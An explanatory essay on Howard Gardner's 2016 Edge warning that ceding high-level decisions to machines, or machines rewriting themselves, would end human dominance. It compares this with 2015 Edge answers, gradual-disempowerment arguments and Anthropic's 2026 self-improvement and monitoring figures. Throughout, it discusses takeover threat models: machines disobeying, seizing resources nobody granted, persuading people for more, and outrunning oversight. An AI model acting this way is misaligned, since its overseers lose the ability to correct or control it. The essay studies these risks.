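# Howard Gardner's Edge essay on ceding decisions to machines

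## Did Gardner answer Edge's 2015 question about thinking machines?

The psychologist Howard Gardner did not answer Edge.org's 2015 question, "What do you think about machines that think?" He wrote *Our Changing Conceptions Of What It Means To Be Human* (Gardner, 2016) in reply to the next year's question, which asked for the most interesting recent scientific news and what made it important. In that short essay, he warned that human beings will lose their dominance on the planet once they cede "high level decisions" to machines, or once the machines start to rewrite their own instructions.

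### Edge and its annual question

John Brockman, a literary agent, published and edited Edge. Each January he asked a large group of scientists, writers and artists one question, posted their short answers on the site, and later collected them in a book. Earlier questions included "What is your dangerous idea?" (2006) and "What will change everything?" (2009).

Brockman opened the 2015 prompt, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), by describing a shift he saw in the discussion of artificial intelligence. In the 1980s philosophers had argued over whether a computer could "really" think or be conscious. Now people were asking how to deal with the AI systems that, many argued, already existed. On the dangers, he cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "superintelligence", machine intellect far beyond the human, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written of humanity's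 "final hour". He also quoted Stephen Hawking, who had made headlines a few weeks earlier by saying that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

Brockman then asked what the machines might be thinking about. He asked whether they would expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government an AI would choose for people, and whether people and AIs would include each other in their circles of empathy. He told contributors to leave out films and science fiction. The question about government comes close to Gardner's worry, since a machine that chooses a government for people has taken over about as high-level a decision as there is. Gardner's essay would have suited the 2015 question at least as well as the one he answered, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

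Edge published 186 responses, totaling about 131,500 words. Gardner's name is missing from the prompt page, Edge's separate list of contributors, and the 186 pieces that Brockman collected later that year in the book *What to Think About Machines That Think*. His absence doesn't show whether the subject interested him, because Edge invited its contributors and may not have invited him.

The 2016 essay appeared in print in *Know This* (2017), Brockman's book of answers to the 2016 Edge question. *Gardner and Winner on Future Trends*, a notice on Gardner's website, announces the essay along with a contribution by his wife, the psychologist Ellen Winner, on whether psychological experiments replicate.

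### Several computers instead of one

Gardner came to the subject of machines through his research on the human mind. As a young researcher, he worked with the neurologist Norman Geschwind on patients with brain injuries, and saw that an injury in one place could impair the handling of one kind of symbol without affecting others. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, Gardner (2026) calls this work crucial to the theory he set out in *Frames of Mind* (1983). The book gave eight signs of a separate intelligence, including that brain damage can isolate it, that it has an identifiable core set of operations, that people develop in it along a distinctive path from novice to expert, and that it has a plausible evolutionary history.

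Gardner initially counted seven capacities as intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, naturalist intelligence, which people use to tell one plant, animal or cloud formation from another. In his account, IQ tests sample the linguistic and logical-mathematical capacities and largely neglect the rest.

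In *Comment on “Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress”*, Gardner recalls that his original metaphor for each intelligence in his theory of multiple intelligences was a computational device that takes in one kind of information and operates on it. He was describing people, though. In *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*, an interview with the education scholar Frederick Hess, he says that when he first presented the theory, it never occurred to him to consider how human and computational cognition relate.

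He was nonetheless well placed to consider it. In 1985 he published *The Mind's New Science*, a history of cognitive science, which tries to join psychology, philosophy, linguistics, anthropology, neuroscience and computer science in one study of the mind. Gardner (2025), in a post of the same name, looks back on the book as an early effort at synthesis. In the comment on deep learning, he says he had noticed by the mid-1980s that the field was divided. Researchers in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky saw a computer as a device that operates on strings of symbols, much like a sophisticated calculator. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their followers worked instead with neural networks, which change gradually as they repeatedly meet the same sort of data. The two groups disagreed most strongly about how human beings learn language so efficiently.

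His clearest statement on minds and computers dates from 2015, the year of the Edge question he did not answer, and he wrote it in response to someone who had answered. The psychologist Gary Marcus had contributed to Edge in January. In June, Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, argued in *The New York Times* that neuroscientists were too quick to put the computer on the list of failed comparisons, next to Descartes's hydraulic pump and Freud's steam engine. He found their reasons weak:

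- Critics said that brains do many things at once while computers go step by step, but modern computers also work in parallel.
- Critics said that brains are analog and computers digital, but most early computers were analog, and nobody yet knows which the brain is.
- Critics said that computers have no emotions. Emotion might still be a product of computation, Marcus replied, because the brain systems that modulate it seem to turn inputs into outputs just as the rest of the brain does.

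He suggested the field programmable gate array as a starting point for research. This chip has many small blocks that an engineer can configure separately, so that one does arithmetic, another processes signals and a third looks things up in a table.

In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, Gardner did not object to comparing the brain to a computer, but he asked how many computers there were. The older view of intelligence "posits a single all purpose computer", so a person whose computer runs well is smart in everything. Gardner instead proposed several computers, including a musical one that deals with sounds, rhythms and timbres and a spatial one that deals with the arrangement and movement of objects. How well one runs does not indicate how well the others run. He compared them to the sense organs, each of which, he argued, evolved to handle certain inputs in its own way.

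Gardner's reply is a little unfair to Marcus, whom he treats as defending one all-purpose machine. Marcus's article does not defend general intelligence, and a chip with many separately configured blocks is an odd symbol for it. The two men disagree about what the parts do. Marcus had in mind elementary operations, such as building a sequence, retrieving memories or routing information between parts of the brain, and speech and music could presumably both use these. Gardner assigns each computer a kind of content. They could both be right at different levels of description.

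If Gardner is right that intelligence is several separate capacities, a machine may be far ahead of people in logic and far behind them in understanding a colleague's motives, and the first fact is no evidence about the second. Anyone deciding whether to hand a decision to such a machine would then have to ask which capacities the decision requires, rather than how clever the machine is overall. The word "superintelligence" in Brockman's prompt suggests instead that intelligence is one quantity. On that view, people and machines can be ranked on the same scale, and the event to watch for is a machine passing the most intelligent human.

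Gardner sketches such a profile himself in *Existential intelligence*. He judges that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, replicate linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence well, and probably musical intelligence too. He is not confident that any computational system can show intrapersonal intelligence, and he doubts that we can learn much about human bodily skill from even the best robot's. Elsewhere on MI Oasis, his website about the theory, he grants that the linguistic, spatial, mathematical and musical intelligences fit traditional computational terms, but the two personal intelligences never did.

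He has also objected to other people's attempts at the same exercise. Carlos Perez, who writes on deep learning, had proposed three dimensions of artificial intelligence (autonomous, computational and social) and sorted the multiple intelligences into them. Gardner welcomed the effort but suspected that the scheme confused a system's goal with the mechanism it uses to reach it. A machine can make a decision by manipulating symbols or by using a neural network, and an observer may guess wrongly which one it is using. Gardner would also have put language and music under computation, whereas Perez put language under the social dimension and music under the autonomous one.

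At other times Gardner returns to ranking intelligence on a single scale. In the same comment he writes that artificial intelligence has "in many respects" become more intelligent than human intelligence, which still allows for strengths that vary across capacities. But *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* (Gardner, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for systems that are "smarter than human beings", and perhaps smarter than the whole human community. There is no outright contradiction, because a machine that surpassed humans in every capacity he identifies would be smarter by any measure, but this usage fits poorly with his doubts about machines and self-understanding.

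Many psychologists criticize the theory. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some scholars infer a general capacity behind all of them. Gardner answers that the number of capacities is an empirical matter. He might merge musical and spatial abilities if someone convinced him they were highly correlated, and he would split logic from mathematics if the evidence supported it. Critics also say the theory lacks empirical support, and he replies that *Frames of Mind* builds on hundreds of studies. But he concedes that no set of experiments could prove the theory right or wrong, and he likens it to work in geology or evolutionary biology. That is a real weakness in a theory that people might want to use for prediction.

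The correlation among human abilities is a weaker objection to Gardner's theory when the theory is applied to machines, because engineers can build a program that beats every chess player alive and can do nothing else. But Gardner drew up his list of intelligences partly from evidence about brain injuries and evolutionary history, which have no obvious counterpart in a machine, and there is no strong reason to expect an artificial system's abilities to fall into the same eight categories.

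### The note on existential risk

Gardner had written about dangerous machines at least once before the 2016 essay. In *Rise of the Machines*, he commented in two paragraphs on an article about a new research centre for "existential risk", meaning threats to the existence of humankind. This was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, founded by the philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Hui (2012) reported the proposal for it on 25 November 2012 in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. Rees and Tallinn both later answered Edge's 2015 question.

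The University of Cambridge traced the founders' reasoning to the mathematician Jack Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once people had built an ultra-intelligent machine. The critical point might come when computers can write programs and develop their own technology as well as people can. Price thought the machines could endanger people without being hostile. He observed that gorillas are dying out because humans control the environment to suit themselves, and that people could end up in the same position.

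In his note, Gardner granted that the human species has always been at risk from meteors, ice ages, plagues and wars. He saw a new threat in human inventions such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which could easily get "out of control". The word "existential" had caught his eye. Some years earlier he had speculated about a ninth intelligence, an "existential intelligence" or "intelligence of big questions". He had been thinking of questions people ask about their own lives, such as what a life means if it must end in death. He now thought that questions about the survival of the species would use the same capacity. Price had said that human intelligence, long a constant, was going to change in the coming centuries, which made Gardner wonder whether the existential intelligence that evolution has given people is "equal to the task". He also asked how, if it is not, technological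 or biological innovations would affect the future of the species, "or of its successors".

Gardner offers no answer, and he has never added the capacity he appeals to, existential intelligence, to his official list of intelligences. In MI Oasis' *Howard Gardner's Interview with Tiching Blog*, he guessed that it would do pretty well on his eight criteria but said he had not done the research to be sure. In 2026 he still called it plausible and declined to evaluate it. The worry does not depend on whether existential intelligence qualifies, since one can doubt that people reason well about their own extinction without believing in a separate faculty for it.

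The 2019 web addresses of this note and the reply to Marcus are misleading, because MI Oasis re-posted its older entries that year. *Howard Gardner Speaks at ASU* (Pickard, 2016) and *China Youth Research Center Q&A* (Pickard, 2013) also have 2019 addresses, but their datelines are 8 June 2016 and 16 July 2013. The reply to Marcus dates from 2015, because its introduction refers to his article as having appeared "In June of this year".

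The note on existential risk has no such clue. It cannot have appeared on MI Oasis before the site's launch, which was planned for the summer of 2013. The re-posted entries seem to follow their original order, which would place the note between the launch and the Marcus reply. An early date in that range is more likely if the article Gardner had read was *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), a *New York Times* essay from January of that year. The essay makes the same point as the note about the constancy of human intelligence, but it is not certain that this is the article he read.

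## What does Gardner's essay say about ceding decisions to machines?

In his 2016 essay, Gardner makes a claim about thinking machines, whereas his note on existential risk ended in questions. The essay is very short and mostly about other matters, with only one sentence on thinking machines.

Gardner begins with a list of "hot topics" that Brockman drew up 25 years earlier. He sees in it a pattern of fast, perhaps unprecedented progress in digital technology and in the biology of genes and brains. He calls himself a "card-carrying member of the pessimists' society" but leaves aside whether the progress is good on the whole. He wants to know how far it will change people's ideas of what a human being is.

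Human life has changed enormously over the last 5,000 years, Gardner writes, but scholars have generally held that the human genome has stayed largely the same for at least 10,000. He adds the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's point that technology extends the senses without fundamentally changing them. A telescope, for example, lets an astronomer see farther with the same eyes. Gardner thinks that CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA at a chosen place, and mechanical or digital devices in the nervous system break with this history. They alter humans themselves rather than only extending their senses, and so challenge "the very definition of what it means to be human".

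The line Gardner draws is less clear than he suggests. A cochlear implant sends electrical signals directly to the auditory nerve, but it gives its wearer a sense most people already have, and hardly anyone thinks it makes her less human.

Gardner next writes, "And once one cedes high level decisions to digital creations", or once these creations stop following their programmed instructions and rewrite their own processes, our species will no longer be dominant. The "And" links this to gene editing, which changes what people are, but ceding decisions changes who is in charge without altering people's bodies or brains.

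Gardner then describes a happy scenario, in which the changes come gradually, "even imperceptibly", and may leave a more peaceful and happier planet. So he does not treat the loss of dominance as bad by definition. But he sees little readiness among people to accept "a lesser niche", let alone to follow the Neanderthals into obscurity. He expects human resistance and quite possibly open warfare between "old and newly emerging creatures". He suggests that people will follow all this by listening to Brockman's "Third Culture", the scientists and thinkers who address the public directly, instead of reading Huxley, Orwell or Burgess.

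Gardner predicts resistance to "fundamental alterations in our makeup", a phrase that fits edited genes and implants better than delegated decisions. People can refuse a brain implant when they are offered one, but residents may never find out that their city has let a program decide its spending.

### Ceding and rewriting

Set out as an argument, the sentence on machines runs as follows:

1. If people cede high-level decisions to machines, human beings will no longer be the dominant species.
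2. If machines stop following their instructions and rewrite their own processes, human beings will no longer be the dominant species.
3. So either development is enough to end human dominance, even if the other never happens.

Gardner does not say that either development will happen, although "once" sounds more expectant than "if".

Keeping people from ceding decisions to machines takes different remedies than keeping machines from rewriting themselves. A city council worried about ceding decisions can require a named official to approve each one, keep enough trained staff to check the machine's work, and give residents a right of appeal. None of that restrains a program that has begun to rewrite itself. Its builders would have to limit its access to its own code, monitor it, and test each new version before using it. Even if engineers built a perfectly obedient machine, people could still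 hand it every decision that matters.

The essay has large gaps. Gardner doesn't define "high level", which could mean important, general, or made by people in high office. His worry makes most sense if he means choices that set goals or settle serious conflicts of value, since people still control the goal if a machine only works out how to reach it. He doesn't explain why anyone would cede such choices, or how a series of local handovers would make the whole species lose its position. The 2016 essay offers a conditional followed by a forecast, and lays down no rule. He says outright that humans must keep ethical decisions only in later writing.

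### A city's budget

Suppose a city with a $1 billion budget buys software to help plan it. In the early years, the software only forecasts tax revenue, estimates what each department will need, and proposes a budget. The finance director changes what she dislikes, and the council votes. The city has ceded nothing as long as somebody would notice a bad proposal. But if the council approves every proposal without reading it, it has given up some of its control over the budget, even though the rules still require its vote.

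Pleased with the results, the council decides that the software's allocations will take effect unless a majority overrules them within thirty days. This case is hard because officials can still reverse a decision, but to do so they need time, trained staff, and figures that do not come from the software. The record of overrulings won't settle whether they really have that power. If the council has overruled nothing in five years, the software may be very good, or nobody may be checking its allocations. It would be more informative for the budget office to draw up one department's budget by hand each year and explain where it differs from the software's.

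Ten years later, the analysts who used to build the budget have retired and the city has not replaced them. The software moves money among thousands of accounts every day. The city code still lets the council overrule the software, but no official can tell why it took money from a clinic to pay for storm drains, or what would fail if the council put the money back.

By now the city has ceded the decision, if ceding means letting a machine settle a matter when nobody can in practice review and reverse the result. The council voted only for a default, not to cede the decision, and the city lost the ability to review the results as people retired. The software didn't have to be brilliant for this to happen, which is close to the warning about ceded authority that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in his answer to the 2015 question.

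It is less clear whether the city has ceded a *high-level* decision. The council would still choose the goals if it set the priorities itself, such as a minimum level of clinic service in every neighborhood, and let the software decide each budget line within them. But small decisions can add up to a policy that nobody chose. A library budget that loses 1% a year, for example, is 18% smaller after twenty years.

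Even at the worst point in this story, human beings are as dominant as before. The state government can step in, and residents can elect a council that switches the software off and puts up with a bad year. For Gardner's conclusion to follow, something like this has to happen in a great many places, with nobody left outside who can intervene.

### Why people would hand decisions over

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer the kind of mechanism that Gardner leaves out. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason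 to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If machines do the work and generate the revenue, that reason weakens, much as it does in states that depend on oil revenue.

Competition pushes companies and states to cede decisions to machines. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower than a rival that does not, and it may go out of business. States face similar pressure from other states, and their administrators can replace human staff with cheaper, more consistent machines. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which is how the city in the example came to have no analysts.

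Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one system will strain another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies' profits and paid everyone an income, it would deal with poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich while steadily losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Under relative disempowerment, they describe nations where people still vote but "in practice the high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens and even politicians". The wording is close to Gardner's, and so are the apparent benefits, which include less crime and better public services. But Gardner's happy scenario includes gradual, imperceptible change, which Kulveit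 and colleagues consider a large part of the danger because prosperity can mask the loss of influence until people can no longer undo it.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, makes the most direct objection. It argues that in the convincing versions of the story, either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what people want from them, or a small group of humans ends up with power. The writer has heard no version that avoids both and is still as plausible as AI systems seeking power or people using AI to stage a coup. The post allows, though, that milder misalignment, without power-seeking, might be a distinct danger worth some thought.

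The objection is strong in the city example. If the software does what the council wants and gives accurate answers, the council can ask it whether the city is losing control of its budget, and act on the reply. If the software instead does what its vendor wants, the vendor's owners run the city, and they are human. Gardner's conclusion would then be false as worded, because members of our species would still dominate even if most people had no say.

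Kulveit and colleagues hold that each AI system can follow its own instructions while the whole society drifts away from what people want. That is plausible when the problem is coordination. The council might learn from an honest program that it has lost control, that every rival city has too, and that taking control back alone would drive employers away. Honest advice wouldn't keep those employers from leaving. The objection therefore does little to weaken the account of how a city or a company comes to cede a decision, but it does weaken the step from many ceded decisions to a species that has lost its position, and Gardner's argument depends on that step.

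Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. He says that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, not feedback that would slow the process, so in their scenario society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects serious conflict before machines reach any decisive threshold, because people act on what they believe is coming. He calls such a break a "social singularity". Gardner's forecast of resistance is an early version of this idea, without the sociological analysis.

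Jedlička overstates the omission somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion, and that governments with AI-run security forces might stop unrest before it put pressure on them. These are reasons to expect resistance to fail, but they don't show that people won't resist. If Gardner and Jedlička are right to expect a fight, the handover will be less smooth than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, because people won't yet have ceded the decisions they are still fighting over.

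### Machines that help build machines

Gardner's other scenario for the end of human dominance is a machine that stops following its instructions and rewrites its own processes. These two things can happen separately. The neural networks he had known about since the 1980s change their own connections as they learn because their designers set them up that way, and a machine can stop following instructions without changing itself. If ordinary learning counted as rewriting, machines would have been rewriting themselves for decades without ending human dominance, so he presumably means a machine that changes itself in ways its makers did not authorize.

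The nearest thing under way in 2026 is recursive self-improvement, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things to track: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents that do the work, and how the company divides its computing power.

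In August, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it. The figures are Anthropic's own, based on a scale from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that tracks the technology.

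METR, an outside nonprofit, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it found the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thinks much of the acceleration came from AI's own help. It also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

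So Claude does much of the work of building its successors. This differs from a machine rewriting itself in Gardner's sense, because a model that writes training code for the next model doesn't change its own processes, and it is doing what the company asked. The 26% measures who leads the work and isn't evidence of disobedience. Anthropic's figures on blocked actions are more relevant to disobedience, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000 in the month, but that total doesn't separate attempts to break a rule from honest mistakes and false alarms.

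The figures are more relevant to ceding. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that an AI that leads makes more consequential decisions than one that collaborates, such as which direction the research should take. Choosing a research direction sets a goal, so it is a high-level decision by any reasonable reading of Gardner's phrase. His two routes meet here, since machines could come to redesign machines without rebelling, because people had let them choose what to work on.

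Anthropic has not ceded the choice so long as its staff can review the work and reverse it, but that is getting harder. About 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a billion actions a month is more than 370 a second, far too many for people to check one by one. Anthropic's position resembles the city's when the software's budget took effect by default. Its staff can still stop a project or decline to release a model, but these powers apply to whole projects and models, not to individual actions.

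Outsiders can check even less. METR, a nonprofit, discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition pushes companies to drop human oversight. Here, competition also limited what the public could learn.

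AI companies have begun to discuss remedies for self-improvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Gardner's essay has no explicit rule of this kind. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on measures such as pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model compresses text after its first phase of training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan sees advantages in pretraining loss but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could therefore make its models much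 better at AI research without changing their pretraining loss, and the measure would not show whether a person or a machine had chosen the research.

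## How does Gardner's view compare with the answers to the 2015 question?

Both of Gardner's routes to the end of human dominance, people ceding decisions to machines and machines rewriting themselves, had come up a year earlier in the answers to Edge's 2015 question. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, recalls that contributors did not see one another's responses before submitting. They disagreed mostly about where the danger comes from. Some blamed the authority people give to machines, others blamed the goals machines pursue, and some saw little danger at all.

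### Trusting machines too much

Daniel Dennett's answer is the closest to Gardner's worry about ceding decisions to machines. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compares the idea of a machine takeover to an urban legend. He thinks it distracts people from a nearer danger, "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Dennett describes people ceding decisions to machines through a series of sensible steps. They would be foolish to do long sums by hand when they own a calculator, and a GPS tracks their position better than they can. If IBM's Watson turns out to diagnose better than human experts, Dennett argues, doctors will be morally obliged to use its results, and a doctor who defies them will invite a malpractice suit.

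An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the program is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 90. If she follows her own judgment whenever they disagree, her patients get the right answer in only 90 cases. She improves on the program only if she can tell which of its verdicts are wrong, and often she can't. After a few lawsuits she still has the right to overrule it, but she will hardly ever dare to. Taking a machine's advice differs from ceding the decision to it, but the difference shrinks when ignoring the advice is too risky.

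The argument works for diagnosis because a diagnosis is right or wrong. It is weaker for the choice of treatment, to which Dennett also applies it. A program might tell a patient which cancer she has and how many months each drug would probably add, but whether two more months are worth the side effects depends on what she cares about. The program's record on diagnoses doesn't settle that. Gardner's phrase "high level" best fits this kind of choice.

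Dennett has no objection to handing over the drudgery of thought, provided people keep their own skills and don't delude themselves about what the machines understand. His main worry is that machines will be given authority beyond their competence, so it shrinks as they improve. Gardner worries about machines displacing people, and a machine that makes every important decision does that just as thoroughly whether it decides well or badly. His worry probably grows as machines improve, since people hand more over to machines they have good reason to trust.

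The contrast is less clear for the loss of skills. People practice less as machines improve, so this part of Dennett's worry also grows as machines improve. But he fears a breakdown. He thinks people depend on the Internet so heavily that a crash could lead them to destroy society within days. Gardner would still worry even if the machines never failed.

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist, and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, side with Dennett on this in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015). They write that programmers understand each step a machine takes, but that it takes billions of steps and the resulting behavior is not evident from the program. They ask how anyone would know when the machine has left the part of the problem it is good at. In the extracts in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's selection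 from 32 answers by computer professionals, they allow that people may never follow the steps, and that a robust sense of when to trust the machine may be enough.

In *Machines That Think*, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson (2015) welcomes computers for operations that people fully understand but objects to using them in situations that people don't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan would let a reliable but opaque machine decide, and Bateson apparently would not. Her examples don't quite support her, because they are all of machines doing badly. A spell-checker changed "rendezvous" to "render vows" in one of her emails, and drones that choose their own targets have tended to attack wedding parties. Better software would fix the first mistake and perhaps reduce the second. She is more convincing when she remarks that writers let a spell-checker's corrections stand without reading them because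 it is tempting to leave the decision to the machine. Of the decisions in her two examples, only the choice of whom to kill is a high-level one.

### Who answers for the machine

The technology writer Nicholas Carr gave the most concrete case of lost control. In the answer he posted on his blog, Rough Type (2015), he describes how the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new automated program on 1 August 2012, and a bug caused it to flood the exchanges with irrational orders. Knight's programmers took forty-five minutes to find and fix the problem. By then the software had made more than four million deals and $7 billion in errant trades, which nearly bankrupted the firm.

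For those forty-five minutes, nobody at Knight could in practice review and reverse the program's decisions, so the firm had unintentionally ceded them. Knight had set the goal, so these were not high-level decisions, and the damage came from the program's speed. Carr's case is therefore better evidence that people can lose control of a machine without ambitions or great intelligence than that the human species is losing its position.

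Carr also raises a concern missing from Gardner's essay, that the people who run software gain power over the people it monitors and steers, because its workings and the intentions behind it are invisible. He compares this situation to the nineteenth century, when industry had outgrown anyone's ability to keep track of it and trains crashed as a result. Data processing, beginning with punch cards, solved that problem, but now people can't keep track of data processing itself. In Carr's account, everyone outside the company or agency that owns the software loses, whereas Gardner writes only of "our species", as if it would win or lose together.

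The political scientist Margaret Levi thinks that whether machines should take over depends on the kind of decision. In *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think*, Levi (2015) says machines "may and should take over tasks they do better than humans", and she looks forward to the end of dehumanizing labor. But she holds that humans are responsible for designing society and for ensuring that people keep getting better at making judgments. Like Gardner's worry, hers would remain however much machines improved, and her position resembles his later claim that people are the planet's guardians.

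Levi also gives a reason to distrust Gardner's happy scenario of a more peaceful planet. She writes that bread and circuses might placate people and leave them in a society they don't really want, which could be "harmlessly vacuous" without even being dystopian. She says a machine's values depend "at least initially" on the people who make and manage it, but she doesn't explain what happens after that.

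Gardner feared that people would cede high-level decisions to machines, and Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist, wanted them to do so deliberately. In MIRI's extracts, he argues that it might be bad if people chose the ethics of intelligent machines, because human self-interest has never overcome crime or war. He would let the machines evolve a superior ethics of their own, though choosing that ethics is perhaps the highest-level decision people could give away. People would also need some standard of their own to tell whether the new ethics was superior or merely different, and on his account human standards are the problem.

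Joscha Bach, another of the computer scientists MIRI quotes, doubted that anyone would have much choice. He expected AI to replace administrators and military strategists, and thought every large company and government would have to use generally intelligent machines or face extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* described the same competitive pressure ten years later. This pressure explains why people might cede decisions even if they agree with Levi.

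### Machines with the wrong goals

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his answer for Edge, starts from how AI researchers define a good decision. The machine gives every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action open to it, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the products. Then it takes the action with the highest total:

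expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Russell writes that researchers had become much better at estimating the probabilities and searching through the actions, but treated the utilities as something that came from outside. He therefore argues that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". Suppose the city with the budgeting software uses it to shorten the average wait at public clinics. A mediocre program cuts the wait from forty minutes to thirty by hiring nurses. A stronger one does better by the city's measure, cutting the wait to twenty minutes by cancelling the evening sessions, when the lines are longest.

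Russell proposes that machines learn what people value by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning works out that she values coffee, without adopting that preference itself. He doesn't think this will be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed and their values differ from place to place. But he is hopeful, partly because there is so much evidence of what people do and what they think of it, and partly because a cautious machine unsure of human values could talk to people at length before doing anything serious.

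If Russell's program succeeded completely, the city's software would settle the budget just as the residents would want. That would solve Russell's problem, but Gardner's condition for the end of human dominance would still be met. Someone who values control only for its results would see nothing wrong with this, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would object. Gardner doesn't choose between these views in his essay. Even someone who cares only about results has a practical reason to keep control, though. Russell admits that nobody knows how much a more capable machine magnifies a small error in its values, and people who can no longer review its decisions would have trouble finding the error.

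Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the goal problem further in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015). He relies on David Hume's point that one can't derive how the world ought to be from a description of how it is. For any mind that prefers a galaxy of happy creatures to a galaxy of paperclips, one can imagine an almost identical mind, with the same knowledge and skill at planning, that has the opposite preference. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't bring better goals. In his example, programmers train a machine on pictures of smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and everyone takes this as a success. Once it is clever enough, it covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces.

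Yudkowsky doesn't think machines should serve people forever. He would accept the outcome Gardner warns about, the end of human dominance, if it were followed by a diverse civilization whose members were mostly happy. The catastrophe he fears doesn't require anyone to cede decisions either. He writes that if a powerful enough mind exists, what it wants is probably what will happen.

### Preventing an intelligence explosion

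Gardner's other scenario, machines that rewrite their own processes, has its best counterpart in the answer of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argues that runaway self-improvement won't happen by accident. It needs a system that repeats four steps:

1. It runs experiments on the world, because reasoning alone rarely produces new knowledge.
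2. It finds simplifying structures, or shortcuts, in hard problems.
3. It uses the shortcuts to design new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives these new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can start again at the first step.

The second step matters because the work needed to solve most interesting problems grows exponentially with their size, so raw speed helps little. If each added item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items.

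Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He wanted strict limits on the resources a machine may give to the machines it designs. He said engineers limit the resources of new systems every day, and he treated the "devious" machine that talks people into giving it more as science fiction.

Gardner writes that the machines cease to follow their instructions, while in Dietterich's account somebody first has to let a machine hand out autonomy and computing power, which is itself a decision to cede. If Dietterich is right, much of Gardner's second danger, that machines stop obeying, depends on the first, that people cede decisions to them. A skeptic might reply that not all of it does, because a machine could take resources that nobody granted. But a machine may not need to trick anyone, because companies racing one another have their own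 reasons to grant it resources.

Dietterich also considered regulating the third step, and said that virtually no AI systems then designed new algorithms or devices. The chance to do that has largely passed, since Claude now leads some of Anthropic's AI research, but regulators could still draw a line at the fourth step.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, doubted the intelligence explosion for a reason that Gardner might have given. In MIRI's extracts, he complains that Jack Good's ultra-intelligent machine treats intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". Norvig had just spent an hour thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution. He is fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster, which could fit six weeks' thought into that hour, wouldn't find one either. This is a good reason to expect less from superintelligence, but a government could still hand a machine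 a problem that no amount of intelligence will solve.

### The case against fear

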